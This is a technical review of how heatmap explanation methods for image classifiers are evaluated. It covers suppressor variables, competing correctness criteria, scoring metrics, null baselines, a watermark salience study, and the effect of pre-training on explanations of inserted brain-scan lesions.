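An earlier paper, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021), found the same on slightly larger images. It generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The label affected the upper left and lower left corners, and a strong distractor unrelated to the label affected the upper left and upper right. Most methods marked the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor, even when the classifier was almost perfect. Layer-wise relevance propagation gave that corner more importance than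 the lower left, which contained only the signal.

Methods built on the pattern idea did best, but their heatmaps for single images hardly differed from the average over the dataset. That is a serious weakness if the lesion is in a different place in every scan. PatternLocal, from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, is an attempt to adapt the idea to individual images.

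Inserting lesions into real tissue creates many pixels like B, because neighboring pixels usually have similar brightness. Suppose a lesion darkens tissue by 30%. A pixel with a brightness of 0.56 could be healthy tissue, or a lesion in tissue that had a brightness of 0.8 before. A healthy pixel next to it with a brightness of 0.8 makes the lesion more likely. The model has to compare the two pixels, although the healthy one carries no information about the label by itself. Pixels like B no longer help the model if the lesion overwrites the tissue completely.

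If the background pixels were random and independent, neighboring pixels would carry no information about each other. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) found that explanation methods mostly scored worse when the background noise was smooth enough that neighboring pixels resembled each other.

Suppressors also occur in real data. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) describes them in brain imaging, where a linear model that decodes brain activity gives a negative weight to an uninformative voxel to cancel noise. How much suppressors distort heatmaps of real scans is unknown. Wilming and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the effect is hard to estimate and may differ a lot between applications.

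### Association with the label or faithfulness to the model

Several of these researchers have turned the example into a general demand. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call it the statistical association property. If an explanation method marks a feature $X_j$ as important, then $X_j$ must have a statistical association with the label $Y$:

$$X_j \text{ marked as important} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

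By this standard, a method may leave out a feature that is associated with the label, but it must not mark one that isn't. A heatmap that marks B is therefore wrong.

Others want a heatmap to be faithful to whatever the model computes. The model computes A − B, so by their standard a heatmap that leaves out B is wrong.

The best argument for the association criterion is that the weight on B cancels the effect of tissue brightness. If the patient's tissue were 20 units brighter, A and B would both rise by 20 and the output would stay the same. Telling a doctor that the model "based its decision" on healthy tissue is misleading when the model subtracts that tissue's brightness to remove its effect. The doctor may conclude that the tissue is diseased or distrust a model that works well.

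Haufe and colleagues make the same point about a hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex. The model may be using sex to predict job performance or to remove the effect of sex from another feature. The first would be a reason to reject the model and the second might be a reason to keep it, but the importance score doesn't show which is happening.

The case for judging a heatmap by its faithfulness to the model starts from the fact that the model receives only numbers representing the tissue. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish the properties of a real object from the values the algorithm receives. They argue that an explanation of the algorithm concerns only how its output depends on those values. If changing one input value alone changes the output, the output depends on that value, whatever caused the change.

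One objection is that B never changes alone. A scan with A at 70 and B at 30 would give an output of 40, but the table contains no such scan. Wilming and colleagues argued in 2021 that editing correlated pixels separately therefore reveals little about how a model behaves in its intended use. The same objection applies to tests that delete a pixel and measure how much worse the model performs. These tests count B as important because deleting it makes the model worse. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a similar complaint from risk management, where methods that ignore correlations can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features.

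But pixels do sometimes change alone. Suppose a fault in the detector lowers B from 60 to 50 in a healthy scan. A − B rises from 0 to 10, and the model detects a lesion that doesn't exist. An engineer who wants to know how the model can fail needs a heatmap that marks B.

Association can also lead to the opposite mistake, giving credit to a feature that the model ignores. Janzing and colleagues show this with Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its features according to how much each one adds, averaged over all possible orders of adding them. Computing these values requires the model's output when some features are missing. One can fill in the missing features either without regard to the known ones or with values that usually occur together with them.

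In their example, the model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but the two features are always equal in the data. The second option gives $x_2$ half the credit. The association criterion would not catch this, because $x_2$ is associated with the label if $x_1$ is. Wilming and colleagues sensibly suggest fixing this by marking only features that are associated with the label and also influence the model. In the table, only A meets both conditions.

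The criterion has another gap, which Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, concede. Two features can determine the label together although neither has an association with it alone. If each is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the label is their product, knowing one of them doesn't help at all. (The paper prints the example with the values 0 and 1, for which it fails: the product can be 1 only if both features are 1, so each does have an association with the label.)

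This gap affects inserted lesions. If lesions lie at random places and both shapes cover the same area on average, a given pixel is bright about equally often in both classes. Marking the lesion could then count as an error if the criterion is applied strictly to one pixel at a time. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also accepting pixels that are linked to the label by construction. This is reasonable, but the correct answer then comes from how the images were made rather than from a statistical test.

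Martin and Haufe want to keep combinations of features without letting suppressors back in. Their example is a blood test for diabetes taken after breakfast:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

Here $G$ is the measured glucose, $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten, $Y$ is 1 for diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise. A breakfast with $C = 100$ raises the reading by 40, as much as diabetes does. A large breakfast therefore makes a high reading less alarming, and ordinary Shapley values make carbohydrates appear to protect against diabetes. The proposed version measures what $C$ would reveal about diabetes if $G$ were set by hand instead of measured. The reading would then no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, so $C$ gets a score of zero.

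The calculation requires knowing what causes what. An experimenter who inserts lesions knows much of this, but for real disease it is often uncertain.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice between the two kinds of Shapley values depends on the application. They tested both kinds on two problems. The first was predicting whether borrowers would default on a loan. For each applicant, they replaced up to ten of the highest-ranked features with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the ranking that ignored correlations, because that ranking gave credit only to features the model used.

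The second problem was to find genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. The researchers took real gene measurements from leukemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. This time the ranking that accounted for correlations identified more of the 40. It assigned importance to genes that the model had left out because they resembled others.

These results support choosing by purpose, but they don't settle the case of pixel B. A method can account for correlations and still fail the association criterion. In the 2023 analysis by Wilming and colleagues, both kinds of Shapley values assigned importance to the suppressor.

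The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Haufe and colleagues accept that an explanation can be correct in several senses, and that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs a list of everything the model uses. Association is the better standard for a doctor who reads a heatmap as a map of disease, while faithfulness is better for an engineer looking for weaknesses in the model.

Scoring a heatmap against a lesion mask measures whether it marks what a doctor would mark. A low score shows that the method marks things other than the lesion, but the model may have relied on those things, so the score doesn't show that the heatmap misrepresents the model. An experimenter can test this by changing the healthy pixels that the heatmap marked and checking whether the model's output changes. If the output stays the same even when all of them change together, the marks are hard to defend,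 since they neither match the lesion nor appear to affect the output.

### One lesion of several, or only its edge

The heatmaps of Oliveira and colleagues usually marked most of the lesions in a scan but not all of them. It is hard to say whether this was a mistake, because one lesion can be enough to determine the label. Suppose a scan has four lesions of 100 pixels each and the model uses only one. A perfectly faithful heatmap would give high scores only to that lesion's 100 pixels. Top-n precision is calculated over the 400 highest-scoring pixels, so it would also include 300 unimportant pixels, most of them probably outside the lesions. The precision would be little more than 0.25.

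The association criterion doesn't require a heatmap to mark all four lesions, so in 2021 Wilming and colleagues used a score that penalizes false marks much more than missed pixels.

Deleting the lesions one at a time won't show which one the model used. If any irregular lesion is enough for the answer "irregular", deleting one of four doesn't change the answer, so each lesion looks irrelevant. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a general flaw in deletion tests. Retraining the model without a feature doesn't solve the problem, because the new model may reach the same accuracy with a different feature.

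Deleting all the lesions but one is more informative. This shows which lesions are sufficient on their own, though not which of them the model relied on when all four were present. The simplest solution is to insert only one lesion per scan.

A model may also need only part of a lesion. The inside of a round lesion looks much like the inside of an elongated one, so a model that has to tell them apart may rely mainly on the border. Clark and colleagues mention that the correct answer could be the outline of a shape rather than the full shape.

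The choice makes a big difference for small lesions. Suppose a round lesion has a radius of 5 pixels, and a heatmap marks a band from one pixel inside its border to one pixel outside. The band covers $\pi(6^2 - 4^2) \approx 63$ pixels, of which $\pi(5^2 - 4^2) \approx 28$ lie in the lesion. More than half of the marked pixels are outside the lesion and count as errors, although the heatmap may show exactly what the model used. But an edge filter would produce much the same band without any model.

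An experimenter could score the border and the inside separately, using a ring-shaped mask like the one in *FunnyNodules*. Changing the task so that the lesions have the same outline but differ in texture or brightness would be more decisive. A method that still marks only the border would then miss the evidence.

### Showing that the model uses the lesion

The location of an inserted lesion can be used to judge a heatmap only if the model relies on the lesion. Inserting a lesion into every scan of one class does not guarantee this, because the two classes may already differ in other ways. If the scans with inserted lesions came from patients and the others from healthy volunteers, the model could recognize the real disease and ignore the lesions.

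Zhou and colleagues found this problem in an earlier dataset that paired dogs and birds with different backgrounds. The backgrounds predicted the label perfectly, and the dataset's creators treated them as the region a correct heatmap should highlight. But a model trained on the images was also accurate when it saw only the animals.

Their solution is to make the original content useless for predicting the label. They keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then insert a feature that matches the resulting label. In a two-class task, a model that ignores the inserted feature has an expected accuracy of at most $p^* = \max(r, 1 - r)$, which is chance when $r = 0.5$. Randomly assigning healthy scans to the two lesion types has the same effect.

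On a small test set, a model could still exceed the limit by luck. The probability of getting at least $k$ of $N$ images right without the inserted feature is at most

$$\sum_{n=k}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

For 65 correct answers out of 100 at $p^* = 0.5$, this is about 0.2%.

High accuracy shows that the model generally uses the lesions. To check whether it does so for a particular scan, an experimenter can compare its outputs for the scan with the lesion, without the lesion, and after a sham edit. In the task with two shapes, the experimenter can replace a round lesion with an elongated one in the same place. If the model's answer changes after this replacement but not after a sham one, the model is responding to the shape.

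A heatmap may be right to mark pixels outside the altered region. Zhou and colleagues expected almost all of the importance to lie inside that region if a model was nearly perfect and the labels were random. They trained 100 models on photographs of similar bird species with artifacts such as blurring, a change in brightness or a watermark, and 70 of the models reached an accuracy above 95%. None of the five explanation methods consistently met the expectation. The best, SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, put an average of 69% of the importance in the altered region when that region covered 40% of the image.

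Spreading the scores evenly would have put 40% there, so SHAP's result is not impressive. But the expectation was too strict. The model that computes A − B is always right, yet it puts half of its total weight on B, even though the label depends only on the lesion. A model may have to compare part of a photograph with the rest to recognize that the part is unusually bright, so some of the missing 31% may accurately reflect what the model did.

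## How heatmaps are scored and compared with brightness alone

Even when the lesion mask is agreed on, a heatmap's score depends on the formula used to compare it with the mask. The same heatmap can score 0.95 out of 1 on one common measure and 0 on another. A heatmap can also score well simply because it largely copies the image and the lesion is brighter than the tissue around it.

### Six scores

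In the formulas below, $s_i$ is the heatmap's score for pixel $i$, $L$ is the set of $n$ lesion pixels, and $B$ is the set of background pixels.

ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen lesion pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen background pixel. A tie counts as half:

$$\text{ROC-AUC} = \frac{1}{|L|\,|B|}\sum_{i\in L}\sum_{j\in B}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i=s_j]\right)$$

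Average precision puts more weight on the top of the ranking. Sort the pixels from the highest score to the lowest, and let $r_k$ be the position of the $k$-th lesion pixel. At that position, $k$ of the top $r_k$ pixels are correct. Average precision is the mean of these fractions:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{k}{r_k}$$

Precision at 99% specificity marks every pixel that reaches a cutoff $t$, the lowest one that leaves at least 99% of the background unmarked. It then asks what share of the marked pixels lies in the lesion:

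$$\text{PREC}_{99} = \frac{|\{i\in L : s_i\ge t\}|}{|\{i : s_i\ge t\}|}$$

Top-n precision fixes the number of marked pixels instead:

$$\text{Top-}n = \frac{|\mathrm{Top}_n\cap L|}{n}$$

Oliveira and colleagues used this score. Their printed definition of the lesion set includes every pixel whose value in the lesion image differs from 0 or from 1, which is true of all pixels. They presumably meant the pixels that the lesions cover.

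The share of total importance inside the lesion uses the size of the scores as well as their order:

$$\text{Share} = \frac{\sum_{i\in L}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, call this share relevance mass accuracy.

Earth mover's distance treats the heatmap as a pile of earth and the lesion mask as the hole it should fill. After scaling both to a total of 1, it finds the cheapest way to move the earth:

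$$\text{EMD} = \min_{f}\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\,d_{ij}$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is the amount moved from pixel $i$ to lesion pixel $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. A lower value is better. Dividing the value by the longest distance in the image and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score where 1 is perfect. The XAI-TRIS benchmark, whose images each hide a small four-block shape in noise, combines this kind of transport score with precision.

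### The same heatmap at 0.95 and at 0

For example, a brain slice of 270 by 270 pixels might have 600 lesion pixels and 72,300 background pixels. A heatmap might give its highest scores to 3,615 background pixels, the next highest to all 600 lesion pixels and the lowest to the remaining background pixels.

Each lesion pixel scores higher than 95% of the background pixels, so ROC-AUC is 0.95. But the 600 highest-scoring pixels are all background, so top-n precision is 0, and a doctor looking at the strongest marks would not find the lesion. The lesion pixels rank 3,616th to 4,215th. Even once all of them are included, only 600 of 4,215 pixels are correct, or 14%, and average precision is about 0.07.

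A second heatmap marks 100 of the lesion pixels and gives every other pixel in the image a score of zero. It covers only a sixth of the lesion but marks nothing outside it. The table compares both heatmaps with random scores, with ties broken at random for top-n precision.

| Score | Lesion ranked behind 3,615 background pixels | 100 lesion pixels marked, all else zero | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
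| ROC-AUC | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| Average precision | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.008 |
| Precision at 99% specificity | 0 | 1 | 0.008 |
| Top-n precision | 0 | 0.17 | 0.008 |
| Share inside the lesion | at most 0.14 | 1 | 0.008 |

The first heatmap does much better on ROC-AUC, but the second does better on every other score in the table. The scores disagree because the background is so large. A few thousand false marks are a small fraction of 72,300 pixels, but they cover six times the area of the lesion.

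Budding and colleagues found that, with two small spots covering about 0.6% of the image in total, almost every explanation method got a fairly high ROC-AUC, including methods whose heatmaps mostly reproduced the background. The researchers considered average precision and precision at 99% specificity more reliable.

The second heatmap has a low ROC-AUC because of ties. The 500 lesion pixels it misses have the same score as the whole background, and ROC-AUC counts each tie as half a correct ranking. Wilming and colleagues pointed out that ROC-AUC penalizes such sparse heatmaps, while precision at a fixed specificity (90% in their study) does not. In their experiment, the choice of metric made little difference to the ranking of the methods, so a study that reports only ROC-AUC may still rank them correctly.

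Precision at 99% specificity is measured at the lowest cutoff that keeps specificity at 99% or higher. If no two pixels tie, that cutoff always marks 1% of the background as lesion, here 723 pixels. Even a heatmap that ranks all 600 lesion pixels first then scores only 600/1,323, or 0.45. It can reach 1 only if much of the background shares a single low score, such as zero. Values from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the lesions cover a similar share of the image.

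The chance level of top-n precision is 600/72,900, about 0.8%, so even a precision of 10% can look impressive. A heatmap can beat chance just by highlighting only pixels inside the brain. If the brain fills half of the slice, picking pixels at random within the brain doubles the expected precision to 1.6%. In the same slice, a map that is 1 everywhere in the brain and 0 outside has a ROC-AUC of 0.75, although it contains no information about where in the brain the lesion is.

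### Signs and near misses

An experimenter has to decide how to handle negative scores before using any of these formulas. The share and the earth mover's distance require values of zero or more, so the experimenter either takes absolute values or sets negative scores to zero. The ranking scores accept signed values, but a strongly negative pixel then ranks last. Oliveira et al. and Wilming et al. took absolute values first.

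Ranking pixels by signed instead of absolute values can reverse a result. For the model that computes A − 2B, top-n precision is 0 with absolute values, because the suppressor B outranks the lesion pixel A, but 1 with signed values, which rank A first. However, a signed ranking would put a dark lesion at the bottom, because brightening one of its pixels makes the scan look healthier and the gradient there is therefore negative.

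Taking absolute values can also hide that a heatmap no longer depends on the model. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, the integrated gradients heatmaps still resembled the originals when the comparison ignored sign. With signs included, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. With a black baseline, a bright pixel can get a large positive or negative score from almost any network because it differs so much from the baseline.

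Whether to use signed or absolute heatmap values depends on the method and the lesion, so a study should report results for both. Rescaling matters less. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* normalizes its heatmaps to between −1 and 1, which leaves the ranking of pixels unchanged if it only divides by a positive number. Adding a constant to every pixel would change the share of attribution inside the lesion and could change a ranking by absolute value.

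Only the earth mover's distance distinguishes a near miss from a distant one. Suppose the 600 lesion pixels form one disk in the middle of the slice, and a heatmap marks a disk of the same size 30 pixels to the left. The two don't overlap, so the top-n precision and the share are both 0, as they would be if the marked disk were in a corner. The earth mover's distance is 30 pixels. The longest distance in the slice is about 380 pixels, so the rescaled score is 0.92.

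This leniency suits coarse methods such as Grad-CAM, whose marks spill over the border of a small lesion. But like ROC-AUC, the rescaled score makes poor heatmaps look better than they are. An even heatmap gets about 0.75 for the same central lesion, and a strong mark 100 pixels off target gets 0.74. A reader who sees only the 0.75 might think the method had roughly found the lesion.

### Edge filters and untrained networks

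A random heatmap is too weak a baseline, because a method can pick up structure in real images without explaining anything. Oliveira and colleagues therefore scored three null baselines on the same 2,371 slices as the explanation methods.

Two of the baselines were edge filters. The Sobel filter estimates how steeply brightness changes across a pixel in the horizontal and vertical directions. The Laplace filter adds up the four neighbors of a pixel and subtracts four times the pixel itself:

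$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0\\ 1 & -4 & 1\\ 0 & 1 & 0\end{bmatrix}$$

Inside an evenly bright lesion, where every pixel is 0.5, the filter's output is 4 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = 0. At the border, where one neighbor is healthy tissue at 0.3, the output is (3 × 0.5 + 0.3) − 4 × 0.5 = −0.2. The filter therefore marks the outline and leaves the inside blank, which limits its top-n precision on large lesions. A method may beat the filter on these lesions only because it fills in the shape.

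For bright lesions, the unprocessed scan is often a harder baseline to beat. Each pixel's brightness serves as its importance score, so the baseline marks the inside of the lesion as well. It fails if healthy tissue is brighter than the lesion, so it is also a useful check on whether the experimenter chose a sensible contrast.

The third baseline was the heatmap from a network with random weights, which had an accuracy of 50%. Such a network still filters the image, and the explanation method still processes it. If the trained network's heatmap scores no better, training contributed nothing to the result. Oliveira and colleagues used a single random network, so they did not measure how much the baseline varies between sets of random weights.

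### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In the best-known success for heatmaps, researchers reported in 2019 that layer-wise relevance propagation had marked a photographer's watermark that a classifier was using as a shortcut in pictures of horses. *Feature salience*, a February 2026 study by Clark, Oliveira and two colleagues, tested whether a heatmap marks a watermark because the model relies on it or just because it is easy to see.

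The researchers took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels, and made a translucent white logo with text that covered 1,983 pixels, about 12% of the image. They trained convolutional networks in three settings:

- In the confounded setting, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped to predict the label.
- In the balanced setting, half of each class had it, so it carried no information about the label.
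- In the no-watermark setting, the networks never saw it during training.

The confounded networks learned the shortcut. On new images with the same link between watermark and class, they reached a ROC-AUC of 0.92 (calculated here from their predictions, not from pixels). This fell to 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common in both classes. The balanced networks scored about 0.89 on both sets of images.

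The researchers then took each test image with and without the watermark and computed heatmaps with five methods: deconvolution, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a version of SHAP that uses gradients) and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. They measured the relative importance of the watermarked area:

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W} a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i}$$

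Here $a_i$ is the absolute importance of pixel $i$, averaged over the three color channels. $W$ is the set of watermark pixels, and $D$ is the number of pixels in the image. A value of 2 means that watermark pixels get, on average, twice the importance of the average pixel in the image. The watermark covers 12% of the pixels in these images, so at a value of 2 it gets 24% of the total importance.

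The study set out five hypotheses:

- Informativeness: RIW is high mainly for the confounded networks. An image without the watermark should get a similar value to one with it, because a clean patch in the usual place also indicates the class.
- Suppression: the balanced networks also have a high RIW, because they need the watermark pixels to remove the watermark's effect from the animal underneath.
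- Novelty: RIW is high only for networks that never saw a watermark in training.
- Salience: RIW is high whenever the watermark is in the image, however the network was trained.
- None of these explains the results, or several do together.

The table gives the average RIW for the cat photographs. The last column is for the same photographs without the watermark and shows the range over the three settings.

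| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark in training | Same images without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.06–1.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.03–1.17 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.03–1.16 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.08–1.19 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 0.99–1.13 |
| Laplace filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.07 |
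| Unprocessed image | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.97 |

Adding the watermark raised the RIW of integrated gradients by 0.78 in the confounded networks and by 0.69 in the balanced ones. The increase was therefore almost nine-tenths as large even when the watermark was useless for telling cats from dogs. The Laplace filter, which does not use a network, gave the watermark about as much importance as most of the explanation methods did.

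The researchers summarized this with $R^2$, the share of the variation in RIW explained by a factor. Across all three settings, the presence of the watermark explained 45% of the variation with deconvolution and up to 67% with LRP-ε. Whether the watermark had been linked to the class, measured by comparing the confounded and balanced networks, explained 2% to 3%. Watermarks at random positions gave similar results.

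Salience explains these numbers best, but not fully. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks, and the difference between these and the balanced networks accounted for 10% to 33% of the variation. The researchers accept that novelty and informativeness also play some part.

The high values for the networks trained without watermarks may be partly correct. Their ROC-AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had a watermark, so the watermark affected their answers, and a heatmap should show that. The comparison between confounded and balanced networks is harder to explain this way, because the balanced networks performed almost equally well with and without watermarks.

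The two $R^2$ values are not directly comparable, however, because the watermark's presence varied over its full range, from present to absent, while its link to the class varied only between 80/20 and 50/50. A watermark on every dog and no cat would probably have produced a larger effect of training. The study also did not measure how much importance the heatmaps gave the animals, and it used only one type of network and the methods' default settings. It gives strong evidence that a highlighted watermark in a heatmap is poor proof of a shortcut, but weaker evidence that heatmaps reflect almost nothing of what a network has learned.

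### Brightness or edges

A watermark is brighter than its surroundings and has many sharp edges. To separate the effects of brightness and edges, the researchers reversed the encoding so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information, the absolute output of the Laplace filter did not change, and the networks were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Integrated gradients did the same in the confounded and balanced settings. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermarked area more importance, which suggests that they respond more to edges.

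Much of this reversal follows from the formulas. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros multiplies a white pixel's average gradient by a large number in the usual encoding and by a number near zero in the reversed one. Adebayo and colleagues note that LRP-ε equals the gradient multiplied by the pixel value in certain simple networks. The reversed encoding turned the baseline from a black image into a white one, so the method compared each image with a different reference. Still, few users would expect a heatmap to mark or miss the watermark depending on which of two equivalent encodings stores the image.

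A second experiment changed the lightness of whole photographs. The researchers used 30,000 images of animals and vehicles and described each pixel by hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded setting, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced setting, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter, and in the baseline setting they left lightness unchanged. The networks trained in the confounded setting relied heavily on the manipulation, and their ROC-AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced images.

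Four of the five methods gave more importance to the lightness values of brightened images and less to those of darkened images, however the network was trained. Deconvolution gave lightness extra importance in both brightened and darkened images, but only for the confounded networks, which is how a method should behave if it reflects what the network has learned. However, deconvolution also produced the noisiest heatmaps in the brain slices of Oliveira and colleagues, so one good result of this kind does not make a method reliable.

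### From photographs to scans

In the standard test, an inserted lesion predicts the label and also stands out from the tissue. An explanation method can mark it for either reason and get the same top-n precision. The watermark study raises the serious possibility that methods mark lesions because they stand out, especially when the lesions are brighter than their surroundings.

The size of the effect does not carry over directly. A lesion that covers 0.8% of a slice and gets twice the average importance per pixel has only 1.6% of the total importance. If salience only doubled the importance per pixel, it could not account for a large share of importance inside the lesion. Top-n precision is more vulnerable to salience, because it depends on the few highest pixels, and a bright spot on smooth tissue could easily supply them.

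The background also matters. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) found that explanation methods located the relevant objects less well when natural images replaced a plain black background. Brain tissue falls between the two. It is less cluttered than a natural image, but its many folds and borders make a faint lesion harder to locate.

Siegel and colleagues offer the most direct comparison of photographs and scans. They used about 45,000 brain scans, inserted nothing into them, and trained networks to predict measurements such as the volume of one brain structure. They had corrected each measurement so that only the structure being measured carried information about it. When they removed that structure from the scans, the predictions became almost useless.

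Layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM assigned a high share of importance to the right place on photographs but did badly on the brain scans. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of an image, did best on the scans and less well on photographs. A ranking of methods based on photographs of cats and dogs is therefore a poor guide to which one to use in radiology.

The scans do contain a hint of the same problem. Layer-wise relevance propagation did disproportionately well on the brain's large, high-contrast, fluid-filled ventricles and worse on low-contrast structures deep in the brain. Siegel and colleagues suspect that the method responds to contrast. Size may also contribute, since even a uniform heatmap puts a larger share of its importance in a larger structure. SmoothGrad succeeded with less conspicuous structures, so salience does not always dominate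 heatmaps of scans, but the watermark study did not test SmoothGrad.

The simplest control for measuring the effect in scans with inserted lesions is to make the lesions darker than the tissue instead of brighter, by the same amount, and train the network again. A large drop in precision would show that a method favors bright pixels. Tests of integrated gradients also need a baseline other than black, or the result will mostly reflect the baseline. The spots used by Budding and colleagues were probably dark already, so high scores on them can't be due to raw brightness, although a heatmap could still highlight them for their contrast.

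A more decisive control would be to add a visible but uninformative lesion. In the task with round and elongated lesions, the experimenter could add a square of the same brightness and area to every scan. Unlike a sham edit, which leaves no visible lesion, the square should be as conspicuous as the real targets. If a heatmap gives the square as much importance per pixel as the lesions, the method is not distinguishing informative features from merely visible ones. Removing the square and running the network again would show whether the network had responded to it.

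Training on shuffled labels tests the same thing without changing the images. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly relabeled images until they had memorized more than 95% of the training labels. The networks did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of a handwritten digit, and the digit remained visible in integrated gradients heatmaps. For lesions, a network trained this way is a stricter baseline than an untrained one, because it has learned filters but no rule that connects lesions with the label.

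However, a network that memorizes scans may use the lesions as landmarks. An alternative is to train it on a real task to which the lesions are irrelevant. Oliveira and colleagues had already trained a network to tell male from female brains, using slices without lesions. If lesions were added to randomly chosen slices before training, the network would see them but they wouldn't help it with the task, like the watermarks in the balanced setting. If an explanation method still marked the lesions as strongly as in the lesion task, its high score would come from their appearance.

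## Results for classifiers trained on inserted lesions

When researchers train a network on inserted lesions, most explanation methods mark the lesions better than an edge filter, but a method that outlines them well in one scan may miss them in another. The results also depend on the background, the network's earlier training and whether the score counts weak marks. Nearly all the evidence comes from two-dimensional brain slices and convolutional networks, most of them modeled on VGG, a 2014 design.

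### The same lesions on noise and on brain slices

Budding and colleagues generated 60,000 images for each of their two backgrounds, noise and real brain slices. Of each set, they used 42,000 for training and 6,000 for validation, and held back 12,000. The network had eight convolutional layers and had to distinguish images with two round lesions from images with none. Over three training runs, its accuracy averaged 98.3% on noise and 94.2% on brain slices.

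For each background, they kept the most accurate of the three networks and scored the heatmaps of eight explanation methods on 200 images with lesions. Plain gradients, the simplest method, scored well on both backgrounds. The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation did well on brain slices but less well on noise. PatternNet, which extends the pattern method to deep networks, did better on noise. Its heatmaps, like those of guided backpropagation and deconvolution, mostly reproduced the background instead of marking the lesions.

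A researcher who had tested these methods only on noise would have chosen the wrong ones for brain scans. But the comparison used only one network per background, and accuracy varied more between training runs on brain slices than on noise (a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points versus 0.6). Some of the apparent effect of the background may therefore come from the particular network, and scoring the heatmaps of all three networks would have shown how much.

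In images without lesions, plain gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and PatternAttribution, a relative of PatternNet, marked spots that looked like lesions, mostly on brain slices. The scores don't reflect this because the researchers could calculate them only for images with a lesion mask. Two of these three methods scored well on brain slices.

The marks may still accurately show what the network responded to. A brain slice has natural dark spots, such as fluid-filled folds, and a network trained to detect dark lesions probably responds to them even when other evidence leads it to output "no lesion". But a doctor would read such a mark as a finding, and in screening most scans are healthy. Budding and colleagues did not test whether altering the marked spots changed the network's output, or count how often the marks occurred.

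### Pre-training on photographs or on brain scans

The 2021 paper called for further tests, including some with lesions in both classes. Oliveira and colleagues ran such a test in 2024 to find out whether the task a network is pre-trained on affects its heatmaps for a later task. Medical datasets are often small, so engineers usually take a network pre-trained on another task and fine-tune it, or adjust it to the new task.

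The researchers used brain scans of 1,007 healthy adults and two copies of VGG-16, a 16-layer version of VGG. One copy was already trained to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet. They trained the other to tell women's brains from men's, using 24,924 brain slices without lesions. They then fine-tuned both copies to distinguish round from elongated lesions, using 8,319 slices from people whose scans were not used in pre-training.

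VGG-16 has five groups of convolutional layers. In the shallowest setting, the researchers retrained only the first group, which is closest to the image, and froze the rest. Each further setting added a group, until they retrained the whole network. At each depth they trained 15 networks from different random starting points and kept the most accurate ones. The paper gives the number kept as three in one place and five in another, so it is unclear how many networks each result is based on.

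Seven explanation methods produced heatmaps, which were scored by top-n precision on the 2,371 test slices that all the networks had classified correctly. This selection favors easy slices, because even the weakest networks had to classify them correctly, so heatmaps for ordinary slices may be worse.

Heatmaps generally improved as the researchers retrained more of the network, although for some methods the improvement stopped or slightly reversed at the fourth depth. With only one or two groups retrained, every method did worse on the networks pre-trained on photographs. The difference was large for deconvolution and smaller for guided backpropagation. Deconvolution's heatmaps for these networks showed a regular grid roughly in the shape of the brain. Pre-training on brain scans reduced these traces of the background.

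Heatmap quality also rose with the network's accuracy, probably because more accurate networks are better at using the lesions. This complicates the comparison between types of pre-training, since the networks pre-trained on photographs were consistently more accurate. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with five networks of similar accuracy for each type of pre-training and each depth. Among these networks, pre-training on brain scans gave better heatmaps for every method.

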